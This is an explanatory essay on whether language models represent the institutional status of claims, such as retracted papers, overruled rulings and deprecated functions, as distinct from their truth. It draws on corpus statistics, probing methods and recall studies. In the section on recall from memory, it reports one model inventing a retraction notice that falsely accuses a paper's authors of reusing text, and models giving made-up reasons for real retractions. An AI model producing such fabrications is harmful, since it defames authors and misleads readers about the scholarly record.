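# Do Language Models Represent the Institutional Status of Claims, Such as Retracted, Overruled or Deprecated?

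## How the status of a claim differs from its truth

Institutional status is a standing that a recognised body gives to a claim, a paper, a ruling or a piece of software, and can withdraw. Journals retract papers, courts overrule earlier decisions, medical panels supersede their guidelines, and software maintainers deprecate functions. These acts change how people may properly use the item, but not what the paper claims, the ruling holds or the function does. Large language models learn from text that includes both the items and announcements about their status. Researchers have only begun to ask whether the models represent this status internally as distinct from content and truth, and most of the evidence is indirect.

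A paper published in *Nature* on 8 March 2023 shows the distinction. In it, a team led by Ranga Dias, a physicist at the University of Rochester, reported that nitrogen-doped lutetium hydride was superconducting (able to carry electric current without resistance) close to room temperature. Physics World (2023) gave the claimed conditions as 294 kelvin (about 20 °C) and 1 gigapascal, roughly ten thousand times atmospheric pressure.

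Other groups began testing the result within weeks. Ming, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Absence of near-ambient superconductivity in LuH2±xNy*, made a compound whose X-ray pattern nearly matched the published one, cooled it to 10 kelvin at pressures up to about 6 gigapascals, and found no superconductivity. Ferreira, Conway and colleagues (2023), in *Search for ambient superconductivity in the Lu-N-H system*, used computation to predict more than 150 nearly stable structures. They picked out 52 as candidates for conventional superconductivity and found none that would superconduct anywhere near room temperature. However, Chemistry World reported that a group at the University of Illinois, Chicago, had posted a preprint confirming the result. The paper's status did not change during this time. *Nature* attached a warning about the data in September and retracted the paper on 7 November.

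Eight of the eleven authors, not including Dias, had asked for the retraction, according to the news agency AFP in *Room-temperature superconductor study retracted by Nature* (2023). They wrote that the paper "does not accurately reflect the provenance of the investigated materials", and the journal judged the concerns about the electrical resistance data to be credible and unresolved. The retraction changed how a physicist could properly use the article, but not its wording or the behavior of lutetium hydride. Someone could accept all the grounds for the retraction and still believe that the material is a superconductor. When *Nature* retracted an earlier paper by the same group in 2022, Dias told Chemistry World that the retraction request did not question the superconducting state that the team had observed.

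### Status as a social fact

In the standard philosophical account, facts of this kind have the form "X counts as Y in context C" (Searle, 2006, *Social Ontology*). X is an object or event, Y is its status, and C is the setting in which people recognise that status. A piece of printed paper (X) counts as a twenty-dollar bill (Y) in the United States (C), though nothing in its chemistry makes it one. Searle gives the example of a wall that a community builds around its dwellings. The wall decays into a line of stones that can no longer physically keep people out, but they still refuse to cross it because everyone accepts it as a boundary. In the superconductivity case, X is the article, Y is a retracted paper, and C is the scholarly record that journals maintain.

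Searle holds that a status matters because it carries powers he calls deontic: rights, duties, permissions and prohibitions. These give people reasons to act that do not depend on what they want. For example, the retraction of the lutetium hydride paper gives physicists a reason not to cite its result, even if they want to.

*Human Social Reality and Language*, a later lecture by Searle, explains how statuses begin. Some utterances bring about what they describe. A chairman, for example, adjourns a meeting by saying "the meeting is adjourned." Retraction works in the same way. The editors retracted the paper by announcing that it was retracted, and it would have been retracted even if their grounds had been poor.

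Unlike an ordinary property of a claim, a status has to be assigned by someone with the authority to do so. Ming and colleagues could refute the lutetium hydride paper but could not retract it, whereas *Nature*'s editors could retract it even without its authors' consent. *Nature retracts paper on novel brain cell type against authors' wishes* (Montanari, 2025) describes how they did this in 2025 with a study of the origins of a brain tumour. A status also takes effect on a particular date. The sentence "*Nature* has retracted the lutetium hydride paper" was false on 6 November 2023 and true two days later, but the material's electrical resistance did not change with the retraction.

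A claim's status can also be revoked. Editors can issue an expression of concern, a weaker status than retraction, to warn readers during an inquiry. According to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, such a notice can end with no change to the paper, with a correction or retraction, or with the concerns still unresolved. A status also holds only within a jurisdiction or a version. English courts do not bind American ones, and a function deprecated in version 3 of a library may still be in good standing for someone who runs version 2.

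Because nobody can see a status by inspecting the object, societies attach what Searle calls status indicators, such as uniforms, wedding rings, title deeds and, in publishing, retraction notices. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journal editors, asks that a retraction notice identify the article, link to it, give the reasons and name whoever is retracting it. Something can still have a status without the indicator. Searle cites landowners in poor countries who hold no deeds, although their neighbours fully accept that the land is theirs. In a published exchange with Searle, the philosopher Barry Smith made the related argument that a blip on a bank's computer disk represents money but is not itself money. Likewise, a copy of the Dias paper downloaded in April 2023 bears no mark of retraction, and a database that still lists the paper as valid is out of date. Both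 the copy and the database entry can end up in a language model's training data.

### Where status and truth part

A retracted claim is not necessarily false. COPE's *Retraction Guidelines* (2019) list seven grounds for retraction, and only one, clear evidence that the findings are unreliable, concerns whether the findings hold. The others are plagiarism, redundant publication, unethical research, an undisclosed competing interest, a serious legal issue and manipulated peer review. Plagiarism, for example, does not make a finding any less true than it was in the original paper.

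COPE's August 2025 revision added more grounds for retraction that don't depend on whether a paper's claims are true. Retraction Watch reported that journals should now also retract papers whose authorship nobody can verify and papers whose authors concealed AI involvement. COPE's chair, Nancy Chescheir, said that mass retractions aimed at organised fraud can affect authors who had no part in it, so COPE recommends that editors offer a fresh review before they publish the notices.

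*Research misconduct and medical journals* describes how a journal retracted a paper on the drug MDMA because the paper's authors knew of ethics violations at one study site but neither disclosed them nor removed that site's data, and did not fully declare a competing interest. These grounds do not settle whether the drug works. A false finding can also remain unretracted for months or permanently, because COPE advises against retraction while the evidence is inconclusive. LK-99, another supposed room-temperature superconductor, became famous through a preprint in July 2023. It lost credibility without a journal ruling, because laboratories around the world failed to reproduce the result.

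The table below shows how status and truth can combine. Strictly speaking, only claims can be true, so the rows use the broader term "soundness". A ruling is sound if its reasoning is good, and a function is sound if it works.

| | Standing intact | Standing withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Content sound | A confirmed finding in a paper that its journal stands behind | A true finding in a paper retracted for ethics violations; an overruled case that was well reasoned; a deprecated function that still runs |
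| Content unsound | A false finding that no journal has retracted; a badly reasoned precedent that still binds | A fabricated result after its retraction |

Status and truth are nonetheless correlated, because unreliable findings are one reason editors retract papers, and this makes the subject hard to study. A model that represented only how likely each claim is to be true would still separate fabricated, retracted results from confirmed, unretracted ones quite well. An experimenter who tested only those two groups might wrongly conclude that the model represented status. Only a test that includes true findings in retracted papers, or false findings in unretracted ones, could reveal the error.

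### Retracted, overruled, superseded, deprecated

The four statuses differ in who confers them, in what they forbid and in what they put in the old item's place.

| Status | Who confers it | What it forbids | What replaces the old item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retracted (a paper) | The journal, through its editors or publisher, sometimes at the authors' request | Citing the paper as support for its findings | Usually nothing |
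| Overruled (a decision) | A higher court, or the same court where it may depart from its own decisions | Treating the decision as binding on later cases | The later, contrary decision |
| Superseded (a guideline or statute) | The panel or legislature responsible for the current version | Applying the old version to new cases | The newer official version |
| Deprecated (a function) | The maintainers of the software | Using the function in new code, although it still works | Usually a recommended alternative |

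The last column matters for any test of a model because, where a replacement exists, a model can behave correctly by learning only the new answer. It might recommend the dose in the current clinical guideline without representing that an older guideline gave a different one. A retraction usually supplies no new answer, so the model has to connect the paper with its withdrawal or it will keep repeating the finding. Deprecation also isolates status, because a deprecated function still runs and returns the right result, so a model cannot detect the deprecation by working out what the code does.

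### Overruling, defined without correctness

For one of the four, legal logicians have written out the conditions in full. Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2024), in *When Precedents Clash*, model a common-law system as a set of cases, each with its facts, the court that heard it, a date and an outcome. Write f(s) for the outcome of case s, with 1 if the plaintiff won and 0 if the defendant won. Let c be the court that decided s, and c′ the court that decided a later case s′. Then s′ overrules s when all of these conditions hold:

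1. s is relevant to s′, and c decided s before c′ decided s′.
2. The outcomes are opposite: f(s′) = 1 − f(s).
3. c′ has the power to overrule c. Either c′ ranks above c, or c′ and c are the same court and that court may depart from its own decisions in s′.

Once a court has overruled s in this way, s no longer binds courts in later cases. The conditions cover relevance, dates, outcomes and ranks, but not whether s was rightly decided.

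*A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2025) describes two hypothetical trade-secret cases. In both, the plaintiff had guarded the secret and the product could be reverse-engineered. In the first case, the plaintiff had also disclosed the secret to outsiders, but won. In the second, the plaintiff had not disclosed it, and the defendant had obtained it by deceit. These differences made the second plaintiff's claim stronger, but the second plaintiff lost.

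Suppose the English Court of Appeal decided the first case and the UK Supreme Court later decided the second. By the definition, the Supreme Court has overruled the first case, even though its own decision seems harder to defend. If we swap the courts but keep the facts, outcomes and dates the same, the second decision overrules nothing, because a lower court cannot overrule a higher one. Absent other precedents, it instead counts as decided *per incuriam*, in ignorance of binding authority. Swapping the courts therefore changes the status of both cases without changing their content.

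Judges do overrule decisions because they think them wrong, and the 2024 paper also mentions political, economic and social change as influences on how a court treats precedent. These are motives for what the court does and are not part of the resulting status. The model simplifies by treating relevance as all or nothing, whereas a real court can often avoid an awkward precedent by finding some difference in the facts.

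### Language models and probes

A language model is a large neural network that developers train to predict text. They split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and have the network assign a probability to every possible next token. They then adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts and much else, although nobody enters any facts by hand. Further training turns the model into an assistant that answers questions.

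Training rewards a model for predicting the text as it stands, so a paper's claim and the notice that withdraws it are both passages to predict. The training text also stops at a certain date, called the model's knowledge cutoff. A model with a cutoff of June 2023 could have learned about the Dias paper and the failed replications, but it would not know about the retraction unless someone supplied the notice or the model found it by searching the web.

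As a model processes a sentence, it computes a vector for each token at each layer, typically a list of several thousand numbers. This vector, called the hidden state, contains the information the model has computed so far about the token and the text before it. Researchers can record hidden states, and they often use a linear probe to test whether these contain information about some property. They collect hidden states for labelled examples, such as descriptions of retracted and unretracted papers, and fit one weight for each number in the vector so that the weighted sum is high for one group and low for the other. They then test the same weights on examples not used in the fitting.

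A common score for such a probe is the AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose the probe gives two retracted papers scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two unretracted papers 0.6 and 0.1. The retracted paper scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 75%. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect ranking gives 100%. A high AUROC shows that the property can be recovered from the hidden states. The model may still not use it, and the probe may have detected only a difference in vocabulary between the two groups, so careful studies add controls.

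### Five senses of "represents status"

Correct behaviour may not show that a model represents status, as an example from Searle illustrates. His dog can see a man carry a ball across a line but cannot see him score a touchdown. The dog could be trained to bark whenever a man with a ball crosses the line, and it would often be right, but it would be responding to the crossing, with no notion of a score. A model that responds more cautiously to the word "retracted", or to any mention of room-temperature superconductors, might likewise be responding only to those cues, without representing status. "The model represents status" can therefore mean several things, listed here from the least demanding to the most.

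1. *Reporting.* Asked whether an item has a given status, the model answers correctly from memory, and does not ascribe the status to items that lack it. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, put this question to three models about 161 retracted articles. A model could pass in part by guessing that doubtful-sounding papers have met a bad end.

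2. *Reading.* Given a document that states or implies the status, the model extracts it correctly: which item, which body, from what date. Success here needs no stored knowledge at all. The hard cases are those in which matching words is not enough, for instance when an article in good standing discusses the retraction of a different one.

3. *Acting unasked.* The model lets the status guide its work when the request never mentions it. Asked for a history of high-temperature superconductors, it leaves out the Dias result or adds that *Nature* withdrew it; asked for a program, it avoids the deprecated function. This comes closest to Searle's deontic powers, since what a status does is to give people reasons for and against using a thing.

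4. *Separate encoding.* The model's hidden states distinguish items by status even when their wording is matched and their truth is held fixed. In terms of the table that crosses soundness with standing, a probe must tell the left column from the right within a single row. Researchers have reported a truth direction, a direction in hidden-state space along which true and false statements separate, and a status signal would have to be something other than that direction under another name.

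5. *Causal use.* The separate signal also drives what the model does. Researchers can test this by steering, that is, by adding a vector to the hidden states while the model generates text. If pushing the signal towards "retracted" made a model treat a paper in good standing as withdrawn, while leaving its account of the paper's findings intact, the signal would be doing the work of a status.

A model can pass a harder test and fail an easier one. It might avoid a deprecated function only because recent code seldom contains it, and still answer wrongly when asked whether the maintainers have deprecated it. A probe might also clearly detect a retraction in the hidden states of a model that never mentions it.

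## How often training text records a change of status

A model that cannot search the web can represent a retraction only if its training text recorded it. What scientists, lawyers and programmers write after a change of status therefore limits what a model can learn about it. Most studies of this writing were done for other reasons, mainly to find out whether retractions work. They describe the text that models learn from, so they are only indirect evidence about the models.

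### Citations of retracted papers

Hsiao and Schneider (2022), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, searched about two million open-access articles for sentences citing the 7,813 papers that PubMed, the main index of biomedical literature, listed as retracted in August 2020. They counted a citation as post-retraction only if the citing article appeared in a later calendar year than the retraction, which gave its authors some time to learn of the notice. Of 13,252 such citations, 722 (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction.

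Hsiao and Schneider were lenient in deciding whether a citation acknowledged a retraction. They searched for word stems such as "retract" and "withdr" in the citing sentence and in the five sentences on either side of it, and removed false hits such as "withdrawal symptoms" by hand. They also accepted a citation of the retraction notice itself. If an article acknowledged the retraction once, they counted all its other citations of the same paper as acknowledging it too.

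The relevant share for a language model is lower still, because training text also includes what people wrote before the retraction. The same data include 28,439 citations from earlier years and 6,412 from the year of the retraction. Adding the later citations and a few of unknown date brings the total to 48,134, and the 722 acknowledgements are 1.5% of that. The true share may be somewhat higher, because Hsiao and Schneider did not look for acknowledgements in the year of the retraction.

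How often citations acknowledge a retraction depends heavily on how notorious the paper is. Among the earlier studies that Hsiao and Schneider collected, the share that did so ran from about 1%, for 54 papers on a method of diagnostic imaging, to 47.5%, for two papers on Covid-19. Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper in *The Lancet* linked the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism. The journal retracted it in part in 2004 and in full in 2010. *Assessment of Citations of the Retracted Article by Wakefield et al* reports that 38.2% of the works that cited the paper between 2005 and 2010 documented the partial retraction, and 71.7% of those from 2011 to 2018 documented one retraction or the other. An experiment that uses famous retractions therefore tests a model on papers whose change of status is recorded unusually often.

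Retraction may reduce the number of new texts that repeat a claim. Mohasel Arjomandi (2026), in *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?*, compared 11,788 retracted papers with unretracted ones from the same journals and years. The retracted papers received about 1.3 times as many citations as the others before retraction, and 0.47 times as many two years after it, or about two citations per paper. However, a study of randomised trials, described in Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don’t change citation rates, new study finds*, found "little evidence" that an editorial notice of any kind affected citation. That study also included papers with weaker notices, such as expressions of concern, which may explain part of the difference.

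Some texts repeat a retracted result without citing the retracted paper. *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* traced 1,330 retracted trials and found 847 systematic reviews whose meta-analyses had included them. A meta-analysis pools many trials into one estimate, so a sentence reporting that estimate depends on the retracted data without naming their source. Hsiao and Schneider also describe a case study that followed one retracted paper through two generations of citations. Of 161 second-generation citations, 23 relied on information from the retracted paper without citing it directly.

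### Wikipedia

Developers commonly include Wikipedia in training text, and its editors can revise a page when a source loses its standing, which authors can't do with a published article. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often editors do this. The researchers went through the revision histories of 900 English pages that cited a total of 833 retracted papers, giving 1,181 pairs of paper and page.

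In 336 pairs of a Wikipedia page and a retracted paper it cited, the page noted the retraction from the start. The citations in the other 845 pairs needed correcting. Editors had added 608 of them before the retraction and 237 afterwards with no warning in the text. By October 2024 editors had removed 464 (54.9%), added a notice to 103 (12.2%) and left 278 (32.9%) unchanged. The median time to correction was 3.68 years. Shi and colleagues estimate that about 67% of problem citations were still uncorrected after 1,000 days, so a copy of Wikipedia made two years after a retraction would probably still contain most of them.

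Of the two kinds of repair, only a notice gives a model text that puts the claim and its status side by side. Removing the citation leaves no record of the reason, and the claim may stay on the page with another source or none. If the 336 original notices are still in place, about 61% of the remaining citations come with a warning, far above the rate in journal articles. That figure slightly overstates how many pages record the status, because Shi and colleagues also accepted a tag asking for a better source, which need not mention a retraction.

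They did not count the marks that RetractionBot, an automated program, adds to reference lists, because a reader of the main text may never see them. A model's training text includes these marks only if the developer kept the reference lists.

### Labels in databases and in a training corpus

A developer who wanted to add missing statuses to training text would need a reliable list of them. *(Non-)retracted academic papers in OpenAlex* (2024) notes that many databases mark retractions inconsistently. Mohasel Arjomandi later compared PubMed with the Retraction Watch database and found gaps in both. PubMed flagged 88.8% of the retracted papers in the Retraction Watch database that had a PubMed number. The Retraction Watch database was missing 3,205 papers that PubMed flagged, three quarters of them with notices from 2024 or later.

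Publishers cause some of the confusion. According to NISO's *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024), a recommendation from the American standards body for libraries and publishers, some publishers give the notice and the retracted paper the same DOI (the permanent code that identifies a publication), and some delete the paper's database record instead of updating it. NISO asks publishers to watermark the paper, link it to the notice in both directions and put "RETRACTED:" before the title. The colon distinguishes this label from a title that merely begins with the word "retracted". The prefix is the most useful measure for a language model because it puts the status in the same document as the claim. However, the recommendation is voluntary, and following it doesn't update copies that developers collected before the retraction.

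Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, searched peS2o for the titles of 38,422 papers retracted before December 2022. peS2o is the scientific part of Dolma, a public collection of training text, and developers use it. Gracia estimated that peS2o contains about 12,200 of the retracted papers. For 115 of the 145 that Gracia checked (79%, plus or minus about seven points), nothing in the corpus mentioned the retraction. The title matching failed its first quality check, with 25 of 30 matches correct, but did better on a larger sample, with 145 of 150 correct. An AI model made all the readings.

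Without a notice, a model could only infer a paper's status from other signs, such as whether the paper cites retracted work. Mohasel Arjomandi found that, among 10.5 million biomedical papers, journals later retracted 0.27% of those with one retracted reference and 0.035% of those with none. But 84% of the papers retracted later cited no retracted work, so this sign would miss most of them.

### Court opinions and statutes

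When a court overrules a decision, the old opinion stays in the law reports as the judges issued it. The overruling appears in a later opinion, sometimes in a single sentence. The later court may not name the earlier case, and the definition of overruling by Di Florio and colleagues does not require it to, so a reader may have to compare the two decisions to discover that the first is no longer binding.

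Lawyers check whether a decision is still good law with a citator, which lists the later cases that cite the decision and marks how the courts in those cases treated it. The two best-known American citators are Shepard's, sold by LexisNexis, and KeyCite, which Thomson Reuters sells as part of Westlaw. In KeyCite, a red flag marks a decision that is no longer good law on at least one point. The flag is a status indicator in Searle's sense, but it is part of the subscription service, not the opinion. A developer who collects opinions from public sources gets the overruled case and the overruling one without the flag that connects them.

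The European Union corrects mistakes in its legislation by publishing a corrigendum, a separate notice of what the text should say, and leaves the original publication unchanged. EurlexResources, a public dataset for training legal models, holds the acts as first published, and Gracia found no corrigendum among 337,204 documents checked there. For 1,989 (95.5%) of the 2,082 corrections that a text search could test, the dataset still held the erroneous wording. For example, the French text of a directive on drivers' working time required employers to keep records for at least one year, but the corrected text requires two. In a random sample of 100 such errors, 46 affected the meaning, a figure, a cross-reference, the responsible authority or the scope of a rule.

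These errors also spread beyond official sources. Gracia confirmed that at least 124 of 1,764 corrected passages appeared in their erroneous form in FineWeb-2, a large collection of web pages, 113 of them outside EU websites. A corrigendum supersedes the wording of an act that remains in force, rather than overruling the act. In both supersession and overruling, though, the older text stays unaltered and a separate, newer text changes its status.

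### Deprecated functions and old standards

Maintainers announce deprecations in a library's documentation and change log, but the calls to the deprecated function are in other people's code. *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from PyTorch, a machine-learning library. Its maintainers deprecated `torch.gels()` in August 2019 in favour of `torch.lstsq()`, then deprecated `torch.lstsq()` in June 2021 in favour of `torch.linalg.lstsq()`. An unedited program from 2018 that calls `torch.gels()` shows no sign of either change. To pair old functions with their replacements, Wang and colleagues had to read documentation and change logs themselves. They then searched public repositories and found 9,022 functions containing deprecated calls.

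Programmers are slow to replace deprecated calls. Wang and colleagues review two earlier studies of this. McDonnell and colleagues found that developers eventually upgraded only 22% of outdated uses, and Hora and colleagues found that most systems never reacted. If those rates hold for public code in general, models can still learn from the old calls long after the maintainers have advised against them.

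The technical standards of the internet follow the same pattern. Their editor never changes a published standard, and lists verified errors separately. In a sample of English web pages, Gracia found that 60 of 2,321 such errors still appeared on pages collected more than a month after the error was reported. The corrected text also appeared on a page collected after the report for only two of the 60. The result depends on the choice of date, though, because only two of the 60 errors remained when Gracia used the date on which the editor last updated each entry.

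### From frequencies to predictions

Next-token training turns the proportions in the text into probabilities. The model's penalty, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that many passages state the same finding, and that a fraction *q* of them go on to mention its retraction. If the model gives such a mention the probability *p*, its average loss is

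L(*p*) = −*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*).

The loss is lowest where its derivative, −*q*/*p* + (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*), equals zero, which happens at *p* = *q*. The model therefore minimizes its loss by mentioning the retraction as often as the training text does.

Consider a hypothetical claim that appears in 400 training documents, 20 of which mention that a journal has retracted the paper behind it. Here *q* is 20/400, and a model that matches frequencies will mention the retraction about 5% of the time when it continues a text that states the claim. Mentioning it more often would raise the average training loss, from 0.20 at *p* = 5% to 2.85 at *p* = 95%. Four hundred documents is also high for a retracted claim. In Gracia's random sample of 397 retracted papers, the median paper received one citation from works published a year or more after its retraction.

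A model that mentions the retraction 5% of the time may still have learned about it, because its predictions depend on the whole context. Suppose that 16 of the 400 documents are about research misconduct, and that 15 of those mention the retraction, as do 5 of the other 384. A model that matches these frequencies would mention the retraction in 94% of passages about misconduct and 1.3% of other passages. The same model might answer a direct question about the retraction correctly but almost never mention it in a summary of the field. Further training to turn the model into an assistant can also shift its answers away from the frequencies in the original text.

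The simple count weights every document equally, although some documents influence training more than others. The table shows how the share changes when websites copy a document or developers give some documents more weight.

| Change to the hypothetical case | Mentions of the retraction | All documents, with repeats | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 400 | 5% |
| Eighty more websites republish a news story that mentions the retraction | 100 | 480 | 21% |
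| Eighty more websites republish an article that does not | 20 | 480 | 4% |
| Developers use four of the documents that mention it five times each | 36 | 416 | 9% |

Developers usually try to remove duplicates, which would bring the second and third rows back towards 5%. Many also sample sources they trust, such as encyclopaedias, more often than ordinary web pages. Predicting a model's behaviour from a raw count of documents therefore requires knowing how its developers prepared the text.

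### Joining the notice to the claim

The calculation also assumes that the claim and the mention of its retraction are in the same document. A retraction notice names the paper by its title or DOI, often without stating the finding. A review article may state the finding and credit it only to "reference 14". To connect the two, a model has to link the sentence to entry 14 in the reference list, that entry to the paper, and the paper to the notice. The review and the notice may be millions of documents apart in the training text. The model can predict each of them well without connecting them, and the connection improves its predictions only in the few places where a mention of the retraction follows the claim.

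Training text often leaves out the reference sections of papers. Of the 3,001 papers Gracia checked in peS2o, only three had one. Their absence may be why models so seldom recognise retracted papers. Thelwall suggests that a model may forget a retraction, or may store it without connecting it to the paper's title and abstract. Thelwall's experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Some changes of status are harder than others to connect to the text they affect. Deprecation should be the easiest, because a function's name appears both in the change log and in calls to the function. Later opinions can repeat an overruled case's name and citation, although a text that states only the legal rule contains neither. Retraction is harder, because scientists often restate a finding without the paper's title, and a result included in a meta-analysis may not be traceable to the paper.

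Data cleaning can also remove the notices. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) collected clinical claims for an experiment on hidden states and, during cleaning, discarded retraction notices, errata and fragments of statistics as non-claims. That corpus was not for training a model, but any filter that keeps only factual statements about the world would have the same effect.

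### From the corpus to the model

The contents of a corpus are weak evidence of what a model has learned from it, as one of Gracia's tests illustrates. Gracia compared a legal model trained on MultiLegalPile, the collection that includes EurlexResources, with the general model it was built from. Both are masked language models, which learn to fill in blanked-out words. For 1,602 pairs of erroneous and corrected passages, Gracia calculated which version each model gave the higher probability. Gracia had predicted that the legal model would favour the errors at least five percentage points more often than the general model. It favoured them in 53.0% of pairs and the general model in 54.6%, a difference small enough to be chance. Training on legal text full of uncorrected errors had not detectably increased the model's preference for them, although some of the same passages may also have been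 in the general model's training text.

The developers of most leading models do not publish their training text, so outsiders cannot make these counts for the models that people use most. Even a complete count would not separate status from truth, because writers who mention a retraction often do so to discredit the finding. In the citations that Hsiao and Schneider studied, one of the two most common reasons for acknowledging a retraction was to give an example of bad science. A model could learn from such passages that a result is doubtful without learning that a journal withdrew the paper. It could learn the difference better from papers retracted for reasons other than unreliable findings, and peS2o contains many of them. Among Gracia's matches, the journals' reasons included plagiarism for 11% and duplicate publication for 10%. But for roughly four in five of the retracted papers in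 peS2o, no document in the corpus records the retraction.

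## What models say from memory when asked about status

The most direct way to find out whether a model has learned of a retraction is to ask it with web search turned off. This tests reporting, the least demanding sense of "represents status". Thelwall did this with OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B, Google's Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek R1 70B. All three are open-weight models, meaning that their developers publish the weights so that anyone can run them offline. The number before the "B" in each name is the model's size in billions of weights.

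### Three offline models and 161 famous retractions

Thelwall chose papers whose retractions had probably appeared in the training text many times. They came from a set in *Does ChatGPT ignore article retractions and other reliability concerns?* (Thelwall, Lehtisaari and Katsirea, 2025), which drew on papers with a great deal of social media attention. Journals had retracted all 161 before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' knowledge cutoffs. Each prompt contained a paper's title and abstract, asked whether and why the journal had retracted it, and requested a copy of the retraction notice.

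GPT OSS identified 29 of the 161 retracted papers as retracted (18%), Gemma 25 (16%) and DeepSeek 19 (12%). Together, the three models identified only 36 different papers.

False alarms were much rarer. Thelwall asked the same question about 34,070 papers in good standing from eight journals of MDPI, an open-access publisher. Given titles and abstracts, the models wrongly called a paper retracted 28 times and correctly called it unretracted 48,803 times, a false-alarm rate of 0.06%. With the full text, the rate was 0.11%, though in nearly half of those trials the models gave no answer or ignored the required format. The average hit rate on the retracted papers was 15%, about 260 times the false-alarm rate for titles and abstracts. The answers therefore distinguish the two sets to some extent, even though each model missed more than 80% of the retracted papers.

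A model with these rates would still be a poor detector. In a hypothetical collection of 10,000 papers, 20 of them retracted, it would flag 3 of the retracted papers and about 6 of the others, so about two-thirds of its flags would be wrong. It would probably do worse on less famous retractions.

The models also agreed with one another. If each had picked its papers independently, the expected number that all three called retracted would be

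161 × (29/161) × (25/161) × (19/161) ≈ 0.5.

The actual number was 14. GPT OSS also flagged 22 of Gemma's 25. Thelwall infers that the answers depended on something the models had learned from overlapping training text. That could be the retractions themselves, but it could also be a general tendency to flag sensational claims, which would lead the three models to agree on the same abstracts even if they had stored no retractions.

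A follow-up test counts against one version of this explanation, in which the models look for flaws in a paper and infer that its journal must have retracted it. Thelwall asked the same models whether the MDPI papers contained clear errors in their research methods. Among the usable answers, GPT OSS reported such errors in 58% to 95% of papers, depending on the journal, and Gemma in 97% to 100%. Yet when given the full text, GPT OSS had called only 40 of these papers retracted, and Gemma 15. This is modest evidence that the models distinguish a paper's status from its soundness. It would be stronger if the error reports were reliable, but several of those Thelwall checked were wrong or trivial.

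### Correct answers with invented reasons

When a model correctly called a paper retracted, it often named the wrong journal and almost always gave the wrong volume number. Its explanation tended to be general and at least partly wrong.

One of Thelwall's examples is the lutetium hydride paper. *Nature* retracted it in November 2023, so the example seems to come from outside the main set of 161. Gemma's answer attributed the retraction to doubts about reproducibility and "issues with data fabrication", reasons that anyone might guess for a retracted physics paper. *Nature*'s notice instead cites the provenance of the materials and problems with the measurements and data. Gemma may have stored the fact of the retraction without the grounds, which news stories repeat less often, or it may have stored neither.

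The prompt encouraged invention, because an offline model can copy a notice only if it has memorised one. One model invented an entire notice for a paper in good standing in MDPI's journal *Fractal and Fractional*. It assigned the paper to another journal, falsely accused its authors of reusing text, equations and figures, listed the works they had supposedly copied and cited COPE's guidelines. A detailed account of a retraction is therefore not evidence that the model remembers one.

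### Memory or reading

The low hit rates may also come from the wording of the question. Thelwall told the models to answer "from its title and abstract". "No" answers often came with the explanation that the supplied text gave no indication of a retraction. Thelwall takes this to mean that the models scanned the text without drawing on prior knowledge.

A paper's original abstract cannot mention a later retraction, so a model that followed the instruction strictly would answer no for all 161 papers, however many of the retractions it had stored. The hit rates of 12% to 18% are best read as a minimum for what the models could recall. The instruction may also have kept false alarms low, since the abstracts of the MDPI papers didn't indicate a retraction either. A prompt that asked for everything the model remembered about the paper might raise both rates.

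Thelwall did not vary the wording, so the size of this effect is unknown. An experimenter could measure it by asking about the same papers with the abstract and again with only the title and authors. If the hit rate rose sharply without the abstract, that would suggest the models had been relying on the abstract's text instead of recalling the paper's status.

### Reputation as a rival explanation

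The retracted papers in Thelwall's comparison had attracted unusual attention, whereas the MDPI papers were a broad sample of the journals' output. A model could therefore do well by calling notorious papers retracted. Ruling this out requires a comparison with equally notorious papers that are still in good standing.

Reis, Fago and colleagues (2025), in *Informações erradas, acusações falsas, linguagem ambígua*, gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 references and asked which had been retracted. Fifty were retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher who tops Retraction Watch's ranking of authors by number of retractions. Another 50 were papers by Boldt that remain in good standing, and 32 were valid papers by other people with the same surname and initial. According to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*, the team, led by Konradin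 Metze of the State University of Campinas in Brazil, chose Boldt's most cited retracted and valid papers and published the study in the *Journal of Clinical Anesthesia* in October 2025.

| Papers on the list | Number | Average share called retracted | Range across chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| By Boldt, retracted | 50 | 42.7% | 0–94% |
| By Boldt, in good standing | 50 | 17.8% | 0–54% |
| By others named J. Boldt, in good standing | 32 | 4.5% | 0–22% |

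Boldt's reputation clearly affected the answers. The chatbots called his valid papers retracted about four times as often as valid papers by his namesakes. But reputation cannot fully explain the answers, because the chatbots also called his retracted papers retracted more than twice as often as his valid ones. At these averages, a chatbot would call about 32 of the 132 papers retracted and be wrong about roughly ten of them.

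The chatbots that identified more of Boldt's retracted papers also wrongly flagged more of the valid ones, with a correlation of 0.83. This would be expected if the chatbots differed mainly in how readily they connect Boldt's name with retraction. A chatbot that flagged everything by Boldt would have a perfect hit rate on the 50 retracted papers, but it would also flag all 50 valid ones and would need no information about the status of any particular paper. A hit rate is therefore hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate for comparable papers, and Thelwall's study has no such comparison for its famous papers.

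The prompt may have added to the false alarms because it suggested that the list contained retractions. It described the user as a scientist who feared that some of the references "could have been retracted without my knowledge". Thelwall's prompt covered one paper at a time and included no such suggestion.

### Chatbots that can search the web

Metze's team tested 21 chatbots as the public uses them, and some of those products search the web. Perplexity, for example, combines a language model with a search engine. The chatbot that found 94% of the retracted papers may have looked them up. The published averages mix all 21 chatbots, so they don't measure memory.

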